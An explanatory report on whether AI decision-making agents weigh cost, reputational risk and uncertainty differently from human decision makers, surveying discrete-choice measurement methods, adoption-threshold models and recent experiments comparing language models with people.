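# Whether AI decision makers weigh costs and reputational risk differently from humans

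## What would it mean for an AI agent to weigh costs and reputation differently?

An AI agent is a large language model that makes choices, with or without software tools to carry them out. Its principal is the person or organisation it decides for, who bears the consequences. People and firms now let AI agents pick products, suppliers and policies for them. Many of these choices are adoption decisions, in which the agent either takes up something new or keeps things as they are. Researchers in economics and computer science have started to ask whether AI agents give less weight than people do to what usually holds people back in such decisions, chiefly cost, possible damage to reputation, and uncertainty about the outcome.

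A firm of sixty people might be deciding whether to replace the accounting program it has used for ten years with a newer one that would save the finance staff several hours a week. It would have to pay for the licence, for moving ten years of records, and for running both systems side by side for a few months. A botched switch would also put reputations at risk, because suppliers would be paid late, the auditor would find gaps, and colleagues would remember who had recommended the change. Nobody at the firm can know beforehand whether the tax module works as the vendor promises, or whether the vendor will still exist in five years. A finance manager will probably call people at similar firms and ask what they use, while an AI agent with the same brief can read hundreds of reviews in a few minutes before choosing.

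Agency theory in economics has long held that delegation saves the principal's attention but becomes risky when the agent's objectives differ from the principal's and the agent's conduct is hard to monitor. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI decision support. People can already delegate tasks to commercial AI products. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists several, including Pine AI, which negotiates bills and cancels subscriptions by telephone, and Google's "Ask for Me", which calls small businesses for prices and availability.

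A principal cannot state her preferences in advance for every decision an agent will face, as the economists Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, so the model's own default attitude to a trade-off fills the gap. A director who writes "find us the best accounting software" has not said how much disruption a saved hour is worth. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) describes a new form of the principal-agent problem, in which an AI agent with no preferences of its own may still go wrong because people cannot fully put their preferences into words.

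All of this concerns choices that AI makes. Whether people are willing to adopt AI is a separate question with its own literature. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 practitioners and researchers in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector about why professionals do or do not consult AI tools. We can't infer how a diagnostic model would choose a supplier from a doctor's distrust of it.

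### Three ways to discount a cost

*The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (Feng, Hitz and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI agents may need to see fewer adopters than people do before they adopt something themselves. One reason it offers is that agents may "perceive" financial and cognitive costs, reputational damage and uncertainty to a lesser extent. This could mean either that an agent believes the cost is smaller, or that it estimates the same cost but gives it less weight. An agent may also leave out a cost because somebody else bears it.

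Suppose the new accounting program would be worth $120,000 to the firm over three years. The licence costs $50,000, and the move costs $90,000 in staff time and data work. The total of $140,000 is more than the program is worth, so the firm should keep its current program. Three different agents could still recommend the switch.

- An agent that relied on the vendor's brochure might put the move at $40,000, for a total of $90,000. Its estimate is wrong, and better information would correct it.
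- An agent with the right total might count each dollar of cost as 80 cents, which brings $140,000 down to $112,000. Better information would change nothing here. The principal would have to change the weight, by instruction or by training.
- An agent that looks after the software budget alone might count only the licence, because the other $90,000 falls on the finance staff and the IT department. It estimates correctly and gives full weight to every dollar it counts. It simply does not bear most of the cost.

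Nobody could tell these agents apart by their recommendation, and yet each needs a different remedy.

A language model pays no licence fees and works no overtime. In that sense it bears none of the costs of its decisions, so what matters is whether it counts the costs to the person or organisation it acts for. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, asked models to choose between hotel rooms in Hong Kong for a user. From these choices they computed willingness to pay, the money a model would give up for a given feature. With no information about the user, OpenAI's GPT-4o would give up about HK$1,349 a night for access to the hotel's club. When the prompt said that the user was on a business trip and the company was paying for everything, the figure rose to about HK$12,730, roughly four times the price of the most expensive room on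 offer. In the survey of human travellers used as the benchmark, business guests valued the club at HK$513 and leisure guests at HK$411.

This is a vivid example of what happens when someone else pays, but it is weak evidence that the model undervalues money, because the model was also told in the same prompt that the company wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. An assistant that takes that sentence literally has good reason to ignore the price.

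### Whose reputation is at stake

Reputational risk is the chance of losing standing with others. A failed switch of accounting software would threaten the reputations of both the firm and its finance manager. The firm could lose standing with its suppliers and its auditor, and the manager could lose a promotion or the job. Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues sort such personal exposure into legal, professional and political liabilities, and a human decision maker may face any of them. An AI agent faces none of them because it has no career, salary or professional standing to lose if the firm replaces it with another model.

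Agency theory assumes that an agent has its own interests and that the principal steers it through the pay set in the contract. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) formally sets out the difference between such an agent and an AI system, which is given an objective and asked to maximise it. Because the AI system has no interests of its own, bonuses and the threat of dismissal do not motivate it.

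The statement "AI agents care less about reputation" could describe two different findings. One is that an agent gives no weight to how a choice will reflect on itself. The firm it acts for loses nothing from this and may gain, since human managers sometimes choose what is easiest to defend over what is best for the firm. The other is that the agent gives no weight to the firm's standing with its customers, and so ignores a real harm to the firm. These are harder to separate in people than in machines, because a manager's fear for her own reputation often protects the firm's as well, when the same failure would damage both. An agent without that personal stake will consider the firm's reputation only if its instructions or training lead it to.

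### Imitating, representing, or just choosing

Researchers have tested models in three roles, and the standard for a good answer differs between them.

Feng and colleagues used a persona prompt, which tells a model to answer as a person with stated characteristics. They gave each simulated respondent the age, gender, education and income of a real participant in an earlier human study. The natural test is whether the model's answer matches what that person chose. Reusens and colleagues instead told the model that it was the assistant of a user who relied on it for all decisions. A good answer in this setup serves the user, even if the user alone would have chosen differently. Buchanan and Foster asked models to pick from a menu of investments, without a character to play or a client's wishes to follow. That task has no right or wrong answer, and the choices show what the models pick by default.

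Suppose an agent recommends the new accounting program more readily than a human finance manager would. It has failed to imitate the manager, but it may have represented the firm well if she was stalling out of fear for her job.

Assigning a model a role also changes its behaviour. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports on a game that models a race to develop AI, in which players can make safe or unsafe moves. The human players first took a paid test of their appetite for risk, and their scores had almost no relation to how often they then played unsafe (a correlation of −0.015). The language models were instead given a level of risk appetite in the prompt. Going from the lowest level to the highest raised unsafe play by between 50.5 and 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Because the models followed the persona so strongly, how a model acts when told to play a cautious bookkeeper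 is poor evidence of how it would handle a firm's budget without that persona. Developers typically optimise current models to follow human instructions and preferences, as *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) notes, and reproducing the full range of human behaviour is a different goal.

Even when a model is given no role, its choices may reflect a guess about whom it is acting for. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) offers one possible explanation for its results, that models infer a user's beliefs and preferences from the context and choose accordingly.

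People, too, choose differently for others than for themselves. *I Choose For You* (Agranov, Echenique and Saito, 2026) reports an experiment in which the most common pattern was that participants were more risk-averse for another person than for themselves, meaning readier to prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. The results changed when choosing for the other person cost the chooser money, even among participants who were not simply selfish. Earlier experiments reviewed in the paper found effects in both directions. In one, management students in India took more risk with other people's money. The fair human counterpart of an AI agent that chooses for a firm is therefore a manager who chooses for a firm. Comparing the agent with consumers who spend their own money changes both the kind of decision maker and the owner of the money.

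The most direct test is to keep the choice the same and vary who benefits. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) do this in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, where the payoff of a gamble goes to a human user, to another language model or to the model itself. They also warn that a model's answers to simple gambles may not predict what it does as an agent.

### Why people wait for others

The finance manager who calls other firms is behaving as most human adopters do. The standard model of this behaviour comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter. His *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the perceived benefits of acting begin to exceed the perceived costs, and both depend in part on how many others have already acted. For example, teachers without tenure should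 have higher thresholds for joining a strike than teachers with tenure, because being one of a few strikers is more dangerous for them. An adoption threshold is the share of others who must adopt before a given decision maker does.

Small differences in people's thresholds for joining in a behaviour can determine how far it spreads. Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people, one of whom will riot unprompted, one who will join after one other person, one after two others, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up rioting. But if someone with a threshold of two replaces the person with a threshold of one, only the first person riots. A modest gap between the thresholds of AI agents and those of the people they replace could therefore greatly change how far a behaviour spreads.

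Some things need only one contact to spread, such as a cold or a football score. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, argued that costly, risky or controversial behaviour often needs several independent sources, and they called the spread of such behaviour a complex contagion. Of the four mechanisms they proposed, three fit the accounting software well. Early adopters often pay more than those who wait. A new product lacks credibility until people see others like themselves using it. And it may lack legitimacy, so that whoever moves first risks disapproval until enough others have followed. (Their remaining mechanism, the spread of emotion through gatherings, has little to do with bookkeeping.)

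*Complex Contagions*, a review by Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2017), describes cases involving both kinds of reputation. Physicians held back from new medical technology, even after formal approval, until they had seen several colleagues use it. They feared acting outside accepted protocols, which is largely a worry about their own position. Company boards waited for peer companies to adopt new management practices first, because such choices affect the firm's reputation. An AI agent has no counterpart to the physicians' personal worry, and the boards' worry applies to it only to the extent that it considers its principal's reputation.

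Reputation does not explain all human waiting, however. *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?* (Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues, 2025) reports a paid online experiment with 399 people in which each "product" was an urn of 40 coloured balls. Participants who adopted a product drew a ball, which earned 300 points if blue and nothing if orange, while those who declined got a sure 100 points. They stated whether they would adopt if none, one, two, three or all four of their peers had done so. When they could see that 90% of the balls were blue, those who adopted needed 0.30 peers on average to have adopted first. When half of the balls were hidden, the average was 1.59. Uncertainty made people wait for more peers, which is sensible because other people's choices might carry information about the hidden balls.

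But the average was even higher, at 1.83 peers, for an urn in which every ball was visible and half were blue. Drawing from that urn was worth 150 points on average, compared with the sure 100, and nobody could learn more about it from other people's choices. So missing information can't explain all of the waiting. Some of it must have another cause, perhaps reassurance or a tendency to go along with others.

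It is hard to infer from adoption how heavily a decision maker weighs costs. As Granovetter observed, a threshold results from some combination of costs and benefits, and two people can arrive at the same one for different reasons. Differences in thresholds are just as hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues found lower thresholds among AI agents than among the people the agents were imitating, but an agent could have a lower threshold because it gives money less weight, expects more from the product, has no reputation of its own to protect, or treats other people's adoption as a stronger recommendation than a human would.

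## How is the weight given to a cost or a risk measured?

Researchers cannot directly observe how much weight a decision maker gives to a cost, so they infer it from choices, usually with the random utility model. In this model, every option has a utility, a number for how attractive it is, and the decision maker picks the option with the highest utility. Train's *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* applies the model to any kind of decision maker, including a customer choosing between products and a firm choosing a production technology.

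The model splits utility into two parts:

U = V + ε

V depends on the attributes that the researcher has recorded, such as price. The error term ε (epsilon) stands for everything else that sways the choice. With two recorded attributes,

V = (price coefficient × price) + (quality coefficient × quality)

A coefficient is the change in utility when its attribute rises by one unit. Price normally has a negative coefficient.

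Because the researcher cannot see ε, the model predicts only how probable each choice is. If the errors are independent and follow a roughly bell-shaped curve called the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A) = exp(V(A)) / [exp(V(A)) + exp(V(B))]

where exp is the exponential function. This is the logit formula. Two options with the same V each have a 50% chance. If A's V is higher by 1, the decision maker picks A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 4, 98% of the time. Nothing in the formula requires a human. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) fits it both to people's choices from an earlier immigration experiment and to the answers of language models.

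### From choices to coefficients

Real purchases are a poor source of coefficients because expensive products are often better. A firm that buys the most expensive accounting program may care little about money or a lot about quality. A choice-based conjoint experiment removes this link by having respondents choose repeatedly between made-up options whose attributes vary at random, so a high price comes with poor quality as often as with good quality. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) traces the method to the marketing researchers Green and Rao. In early versions, people rated whole product descriptions. Louviere and Woodworth later had them choose between products, which is closer to what buyers do.

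For their hotel study, Reusens and colleagues combined seven attributes into all 480 possible rooms and paired these at random into 240 choices. Software then found the coefficients that made the observed choices most probable. In their experiments, Feng and colleagues also let respondents choose none of the options, so respondents decided whether to adopt a product as well as which one. The researchers estimated separate coefficients for every respondent with a hierarchical Bayes method, which uses other respondents' choices to fill gaps in each respondent's data.

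Political scientists often report the average marginal component effect instead. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is the average change in the probability of choosing an option when one level of an attribute replaces another. It is easier to interpret than a logit coefficient, but both numbers depend on how consistently the respondent chooses, which complicates comparisons between humans and AIs.

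### Decisiveness is not preference

Suppose that a conjoint experiment on software gives these coefficients:

| | Per $100 of price | Per quality point | Price paid for one quality point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | −1 | 0.5 | $50 |
| AI agent | −4 | 6 | $150 |

A decision maker with a larger price coefficient can still spend more if it also gives enough weight to quality. The agent's price coefficient is four times the human's. If two programs differ only in that one costs $100 more, the human chooses the cheaper one 73% of the time and the agent 98% of the time. If the more expensive program is also one quality point better, its utility relative to the cheaper one is 0.5 lower for the human (−1 + 0.5) and 2 higher for the agent (−4 + 6). The human then buys the more expensive program 38% of the time and the agent 88% of the time.

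The explanation is that the agent is more decisive, meaning that its choices follow the attributes more consistently. Decisiveness, which statisticians call scale, multiplies every coefficient at once. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, show why. If σ (sigma) is a person's decisiveness, the errors shrink as σ grows:

U = V + ε/σ

Utility has no natural unit, so multiplying the equation by σ changes no choice:

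U = σV + ε

The choices therefore show only the product of decisiveness and preference. An agent with the human's preferences and four times the human's decisiveness would have coefficients of −4 on price and 2 on quality. This agent has −4 and 6, so it values quality, relative to price, three times as much as the human does.

Dividing one coefficient by another cancels σ. Willingness to pay is such a ratio:

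Willingness to pay = −(attribute coefficient) / (price coefficient)

Only ratios like this one allow a fair comparison between humans and agents. The distinction matters in real data too. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) fitted a logit model to language models' hotel bookings and found almost no correlation between decisiveness and willingness to pay for better reviews (−0.09).

People also differ in decisiveness. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* allows for some consumers choosing more randomly than others. Hess and Train object that the data cannot show how much of the variation between people comes from this difference. For example, buyers who respond strongly to both rebates and cheap financing may be more decisive, or they may just like both.

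A ratio shows that the agent in the table trades money for quality at a different rate than people do, but not whether it gives money less weight or quality more. Other attributes can help distinguish the two. If the agent also pays three times as much as people do for speed, support and security, the simplest explanation is that it gives money less weight. If it overpays only for quality, it probably gives quality more weight.

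The simple ratio also assumes that each extra dollar matters equally. Some of the models in PriceBench reacted to percentage changes in price instead, so Kireyev calculated their willingness to pay at a reference price of $250 a night.

A more awkward problem is that the ratio becomes enormous when the price coefficient is close to zero. Carson (2019) showed that the ratio's standard error is undefined if the true cost coefficient could be arbitrarily close to zero. An agent that ignores cost has such a coefficient. In the hotel study, when the prompt described a business trip paid for by the company, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an estimated willingness to pay of about HK$92,600 a night for club access. The figure shows that price had almost no effect on its choices, but it is useless as a valuation. At the other extreme, Gemini always took the cheaper room when its user was a student on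 a tight budget. No logit model could be fitted to those answers, because any sufficiently large price coefficient explains them equally well.

Both problems have partial remedies. If an agent hardly reacts to price, a researcher can invert the ratio and report how much quality the agent gives up to save $100, a figure that approaches zero. If an agent always takes the cheapest option, the experiment needs choices where a small saving comes with a large loss of quality.

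### Gambles and perceived risk

Economists more often measure attitudes to risk with lotteries. A participant chooses between a gamble, say a 50% chance of $100, and a series of sure amounts. The sure amount that the participant finds just as good as the gamble is its certainty equivalent. The gamble pays $50 on average, so a certainty equivalent of $40 shows risk aversion, because the participant would give up $10 on average to avoid the risk. Like willingness to pay, the certainty equivalent is an amount of money and does not vary with decisiveness as a coefficient does. Economists use gambles that mix gains with losses to measure loss aversion (giving a loss more weight than an equal gain), and gambles with unknown odds to measure ambiguity aversion (avoiding options whose probabilities are unknown).

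Certainty equivalents can still mislead. People typically take risks to pursue unlikely gains or escape likely losses, but avoid them when gains are likely or losses are unlikely. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) describes experiments by the economist Ryan Oprea in which the same pattern appeared even though participants faced no risk. Oprea argues that people find complicated options hard to value and fall back on rules of thumb. Horton and colleagues asked five models an expanded set of these questions, and the answers gave some support to this explanation. A lottery study of AI agents therefore needs riskless questions of the same complexity as a control, to check whether a difference between agents and people comes from arithmetic rather than attitudes to risk.

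Outside the laboratory, decision makers rarely know the odds and have to estimate them. An agent that recommends risky software may think the risk is small, or may see a large risk and accept it. The first two agents in the accounting example differed in the same way.

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, separate the two by asking for the perceived risk and the decision separately. Six models and 100 people steered a drone through wind, assigned patients to levels of urgency, and divided money between assets. They rated the risk from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted their decisions into five categories, from most cautious (1) to most aggressive (5). An ordered logit model, a version of the logit for ranked categories, then linked the two:

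log-odds of a decision in category k or lower = θ(k) − βx

Here x is the perceived risk, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and θ(k) is a cut-off between categories. The slope β measures how strongly decisions respond to perceived risk. From the fitted model, Sun and colleagues calculated the expected decision at every level of perceived risk and averaged it over the whole range to get a risk-attitude score from 1 to 5. A decision maker who misjudges danger but acts cautiously on what it perceives rightly gets a low score.

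The method assumes that the rating reflects the belief that guided the decision. This is doubtful in the drone task, because the agents rated the danger only after finishing the flight and reviewing what had happened. Asking beforehand has a drawback too, because a decision maker who has just rated a risk may give it more thought than usual. A careful study would ask for the rating beforehand in a random half of the tasks and check whether asking changes the choices. The same approach would work for money. Asking an agent to estimate the full cost of moving ten years of records before it decides would show whether it underestimates that cost or gives it too little weight.

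### When the respondent is a language model

Language models raise measurement problems that are much smaller or absent in surveys of people. The content of the options hardly affects some models' choices. Five of the 28 models in PriceBench chose the first hotel listed in 88% to 100% of tasks. Reusens and colleagues found the same pattern in several small models, along with price coefficients of the wrong sign, which would imply that a higher price made the models more likely to choose an option.

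A good way to correct for a model's leaning towards the first option is Kireyev's, which was to present every task twice with the order of the hotels swapped, and to add a constant to the logit model that absorbs any general leaning. He also excluded every model that chose the first-listed hotel in more than 85% or fewer than 15% of tasks. Making the answers more random is not a substitute, because when this was done, four of the five models kept picking the first hotel and the fifth model's choices became mostly noise.

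Wording is harder to deal with. In the hotel study, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B would pay HK$1,874 for club access when the description mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant, but only HK$864 when the researchers cut those details. Kireyev found similar shifts. Describing a client raised the value that all six models tested placed on a better review score, in one case from $70 to $215. Asking models to reason before they answered lowered it, in one case from $1,020 to $147. The ranking of the models changed much less than the dollar amounts.

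One precaution is to repeat an experiment with several wordings and trust only the results that hold in all of them. Feng and colleagues did this with four other versions of their prompt, including one that shuffled the options and one that removed the model's memory of its earlier answers. The agents had lower adoption thresholds than people in every version. Describing all attributes at similar length would also help.

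Rewording a question also guards against the possibility that a model may have read the original study during training and be repeating its result. Horton and colleagues tested for this with a well-known question about whether it is fair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They translated the question into ten languages and had a model write ten variants about other goods and ten more designed to provoke different answers.

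Most of these experiments have no real stakes. The energy policies and messaging apps in Feng and colleagues' study were hypothetical for both the people and the agents, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but the results may not carry over well to decisions that cost somebody money. Experimenters can give human participants a real stake by paying them according to their choices. A model cannot be paid in any comparable sense, so the nearest equivalent is to make its choice binding and let it spend a principal's real budget. Real reputational stakes are harder to create, because an experimenter cannot easily expose a principal to public criticism.

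Simulated people also vary too little. A digital twin is a model instructed to answer as a particular person, using detailed data about them. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a project covering 19 studies in which twins' answers correlated with those of their originals at only about 0.2 on average. The twins also differed less from one another than the people did. Richer personal data helped only in part. Hung and colleagues repeated six published conjoint studies with five models. The models closely matched how often people chose each attribute level, but none reproduced individual people's choices well enough to pass the test. The models also often got the direction of an effect right but its size wrong, which is a serious weakness here because willingness to pay is computed from effect sizes.

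Some results look more certain than they are because a model's answers vary so little. In the energy-policy experiment of Feng and colleagues, the standard error for the average importance of peer support was 0.5 percentage points among people and 0.04 among agents run on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The second figure is smaller because one model gave very similar answers under 277 personas, so it is not evidence of how AI agents in general would behave. Reusens and colleagues avoid the problem by treating each model, with a given prompt, as a single decision maker. On that view, a general claim about AI agents requires testing many models.

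Finally, companies retire the models that researchers test. Horton and colleagues ran the first draft of their study on versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since retired. Feng and colleagues used one version of GPT-3.5 for the messaging apps and a later one for the energy policies, so a difference between those two results could come from the topic or from the update. Researchers can't rerun a test on a withdrawn model, but they can make it easy to repeat on later ones. Kireyev has published the tasks, the code and every model's answers, and Horton and colleagues have released software that reruns their experiments on almost any model. Researchers can also use models with downloadable weights, since anyone can keep a copy.

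### Changing the price changes everything else

*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) raises the most fundamental objection, which is that changing one variable in a simulated experiment can also change others that should stay constant. In a pricing survey, a real person's shopping history is the same whatever price the survey shows, but the model generates a simulated shopper's history and can base it on the price.

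Gui and Toubia took 40 supermarket products and varied each price from zero to twice its normal level. They then asked GPT-4o mini to fill in details that the prompt had left open. When the price was higher, the model also gave higher figures for the price the simulated shopper had paid last time, the price of the rival product, and the number of days until the product expired. These links are plausible in a real shop, but they mean that the experiment no longer changes only the price. About 1,000 people who answered the same purchase questions bought less as prices rose, whereas the model's purchases first rose with the price and then fell.

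According to Gui and Toubia, the prompt is ambiguous. It can be read as a question about what a customer does when the price happens to be $6, in which case the price is evidence about the shop and the product, or about what the customer does when somebody sets the price to $6 and changes nothing else. These questions have different correct answers, so no model, however capable, can get both right from the same prompt.

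An AI agent can appear to discount costs because it assumes that a higher price buys something more. Suppose an agent sees accounting software quoted at $90,000 instead of $50,000 and assumes that the more expensive program includes the transfer of old records. It will object less to the price than it otherwise would, so its price coefficient will be too small, and an agent that gives cost a lot of weight would seem to give it very little. This can happen even when the options come with quality ratings. Several models in PriceBench preferred slightly more expensive hotels to the very cheapest, which suggests that they treated a low price as a sign of poor quality.

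Spelling out more of the situation has a side effect: whatever a prompt mentions tends to carry more weight in the answer. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a rival drink, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the rival, a rule that few real shoppers follow so strictly. As the number of personal details in the prompt rose from 14 to 30, the predictions first became more accurate and then less accurate.

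Gui and Toubia propose telling the model about the experiment, including that the price is random and the range it comes from. This reduced the error in all the OpenAI models they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average gap between predicted and actual purchase rates fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still very large. The new prompt also changed the model's role from customer to expert on customers, so the disclosure may not account for all of the improvement. Further training on survey data reduced the gap to 13 points, and to 11 when the prompts described the experiment in both training and testing.

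A firm that wants to predict what its buying agent will choose from a real catalogue should let the agent make its usual assumptions in a test, because it will also make them when it buys for the firm. But a researcher who wants to know how much weight the agent gives to money has to rule those assumptions out.

### A design that would separate the weights

An experiment could measure the weights of cost, reputation and uncertainty together if human managers and AI agents faced the same adoption decisions. Each task would describe two new accounting programs and offer a third choice, keeping the current one. The descriptions would vary the following at random:

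- the price over three years, and the money that the program would save over the same period
- whom the trade press would blame by name if the switch failed: nobody, the manager or AI agent that made the choice, or the firm
- whether the description states the chance of failure (10%) or leaves it out
- the share of similar firms that have already adopted the program

The weight of cost can be measured on its own because price and savings are both in dollars. A decision maker who treats all dollars alike should have equal and opposite coefficients for them. The numbers below are invented to show what the results would look like. Each dollar value is a coefficient divided by the absolute value of the price coefficient, then multiplied by $10,000.

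| | Manager: coefficient | Manager: dollar value | Agent: coefficient | Agent: dollar value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, per $10,000 | −0.50 | | −1.20 | |
| Savings, per $10,000 | 0.40 | $8,000 | 1.50 | $12,500 |
| Decision maker blamed | −1.00 | −$20,000 | −0.12 | −$1,000 |
| Firm blamed | −0.75 | −$15,000 | −0.60 | −$5,000 |
| Chance of failure not stated | −0.50 | −$10,000 | −0.24 | −$2,000 |
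| Ten percentage points more peers | 0.10 | $2,000 | 0.48 | $4,000 |

The agent counts each dollar of cost as only 80 cents, even though it has the larger price coefficient, since it would pay up to $12,500 to save $10,000. The manager would pay only $8,000, which is consistent with loss aversion. Their raw coefficients on public blame for the firm are close (−0.75 and −0.60), but the manager would need a $15,000 price cut to accept that blame and the agent only $5,000. The agent's low valuation of the firm's reputation could harm the firm, though its near-indifference to blame for itself does not.

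The row on the unstated chance of failure is ambiguous. An agent might ignore the missing number because uncertainty does not bother it, or because it assumes that failure is unlikely. In a random half of the tasks, participants would therefore estimate the chance of failure before choosing, following the method of Sun and colleagues. The peer row is also ambiguous, because other firms' choices carry information about the product. If peers matter much less once the chance of failure is known, their influence was mostly information about that risk.

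To answer Gui and Toubia, both groups would read that the attributes are random and that price does not indicate quality. Like the agents, the managers would choose for a firm rather than for themselves. Every task would run in both orders and several wordings, on many models.

Existing experiments cover only parts of this design. Feng and colleagues compared people and agents on the same kinds of decisions, and included peer adoption and the option to adopt nothing, but their messaging apps had no price. Kireyev carefully measured the trade-off between price and quality, but gave the models no way to decline both hotels and collected no human choices on the same tasks. Sun and colleagues separated perceived risk from the decision for both people and models, but didn't put a dollar value on either the risk or the decision. None of the three varied who would take the blame.

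## Do AI agents adopt new things more readily than people?

AI agents adopted new things more readily than people in the closest comparison so far. Feng and colleagues gave AI agents two choice experiments that people had already taken, one about energy policies and one about messaging apps. In both, the agents tended to need fewer adopters around them than people did before adopting. It is unclear whether this has anything to do with cost, because the agents may have just given more weight to what others do.

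### The two experiments

Tanase, Algesheimer and Mariani (2024) collected the human answers for *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions*. They recruited 296 Americans for the policy experiment and 300 for the app experiment.

Participants in the policy experiment imagined that their state might introduce a policy on capturing and storing carbon. Each task showed three versions of the policy, and participants chose the one they would endorse, or none. The versions differed in type (a ban, a subsidy or a tax), cost ($4, $9, $14 or $19 a month), starting year, minimum distance from people's homes, and endorsing organisation, such as Greenpeace or the Republican Party. Each version also showed the percentage of the participant's friends who supported it, from 1% to 98%.

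The app experiment worked the same way. Participants saw three invented messaging apps and picked the one they would consider installing, if any. The apps differed in whether they also ran on the web, how users logged in, how much users could customise, and whether video calls could include several people. The social signal was the percentage of friends already using the app. None of the apps had a price.

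Feng and colleagues used the answers of 277 participants for the policies and 284 for the apps. For each participant, they set up an AI agent with a matching persona prompt and had it complete 14 choice tasks. The agent could see its earlier answers. The peer-reviewed version (2026) covers five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the personas copy the human sample, a difference in average age or income between the participants and the agents can't explain the results.

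A common summary of conjoint data is attribute importance. For each respondent, researchers take the gap in utility between an attribute's best and worst level and divide it by the sum of these gaps over all attributes. The shares therefore add up to 100%. Tanase and colleagues found these averages among people:

| Energy policies | Importance | Messaging apps | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 20.8% | Friends already using it | 56.7% |
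| Cost | 17.4% | Web or mobile access | 13.9% |
| Distance from homes | 16.2% | Login method | 12.3% |
| Endorsing organisation | 16.1% | Customisation | 10.4% |
| Friends who support it | 15.0% | Video calls | 6.7% |
| Policy type | 14.5% | | |

Friends matter far more for the apps, which makes sense because a messaging app is nearly worthless if none of your friends use it, whereas a carbon policy works the same whatever your friends think of it. People or agents who give the social signal heavy weight may therefore be reasoning soundly about usefulness rather than simply conforming.

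The agents generally gave relatively more weight to the social signal than people did, and their thresholds tended to be lower. The five models varied, and GPT-5 mini followed this pattern only in part. Feng and colleagues tested their four alternative prompts on GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and both models' thresholds stayed below the human ones with all four. The order of the options and the agents' memory of earlier answers therefore do not explain the result in those two models. Feng and colleagues did not run this check on the other three. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are small, inexpensive models from 2025, and larger models might choose differently.

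### From choices to a threshold

Nobody in these experiments stated a threshold. Tanase and colleagues calculated thresholds from the estimated coefficients, and Feng and colleagues did the same for the agents:

threshold = (status-quo utility − utility of the option's attributes) / weight of the social signal

Status-quo utility is the estimated value of choosing none of the options. The utility of an option's attributes is the total value the decision maker places on features such as its cost and starting year. Tanase and colleagues define resistance as status-quo utility minus the utility of the option's attributes, which is how far the option falls short before friends' influence is counted. The weight of the social signal is the utility an option gains as the share of friends adopting it rises from none to all. The threshold is the share at which friends' influence just offsets the resistance.

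Suppose a person has a status-quo utility of 2, values a policy's attributes at 0.8 and gives the social signal a weight of 2. Her resistance is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, and her threshold is 1.2 / 2 = 0.6. If she has ten friends, she endorses the policy once six of them do.

The formula can also give values below 0 or above 1. A person who prefers the policy to the status quo has negative resistance and adopts it regardless of what her friends do, so the researchers set her threshold to 0. If her resistance is larger than the weight she gives to friends, even unanimous friends can't persuade her, so the researchers set her threshold to 1. Among human participants, friends could tip the decision in 61% of person-app pairs but only 20% of person-policy pairs.

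The average threshold in the policy experiment therefore depends heavily on how many policies a group accepts or rejects outright. Giving more weight to friends cannot lower a threshold that is already 0, but it can make some of those who would never have adopted a policy willing to do so if enough friends adopt it. If agents accept many more policies outright than people do, it must be because of how they value the policies or the status quo.

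In the formula, each additional percentage point of friends who use an app or support a policy adds the same utility. The human data on apps fit this well. But people valued a policy supported by 98% of their friends about as much as one supported by 76%, so the formula is only an approximation for policies.

Decisiveness cancels out of the formula, just as it cancels out of willingness to pay. This removes one worry about comparing noisy people with consistent machines. It does not make their behaviour the same, however, because people with a threshold of 0.6 do not reliably wait until 60% of their friends have adopted. In the logit model,

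P(adopt) = 1 / (1 + exp[σ × (resistance − social weight × share of friends)])

where σ is decisiveness. With σ = 1, the person in the example has a 35% chance of adopting when only 30% of her friends have. With σ = 4, the chance is 8%. A very decisive agent with a human threshold would thus adopt less often than a human in the early stages, when few others have adopted. Feng and colleagues' result can't come from decisiveness alone, but anyone who counted early adoptions instead of estimating thresholds could easily misread it.

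### Three ways to halve a threshold

Besides a weaker perception of costs and risks, Feng and colleagues suggest a second explanation for the lower thresholds, which is that the agents may be more open to social influence. In the formula, stronger social influence means a larger denominator. Weaker perception of costs means a smaller numerator, and it can get there by raising the utility of the option or by lowering that of the status quo. The example shows how little the threshold itself says about which of these has happened:

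| | Status-quo utility | Attribute utility | Social weight | Threshold | Adopts with no friends | Adopts with all friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.6 | 23% | 69% |
| Agent that follows peers more | 2 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.3 | 23% | 94% |
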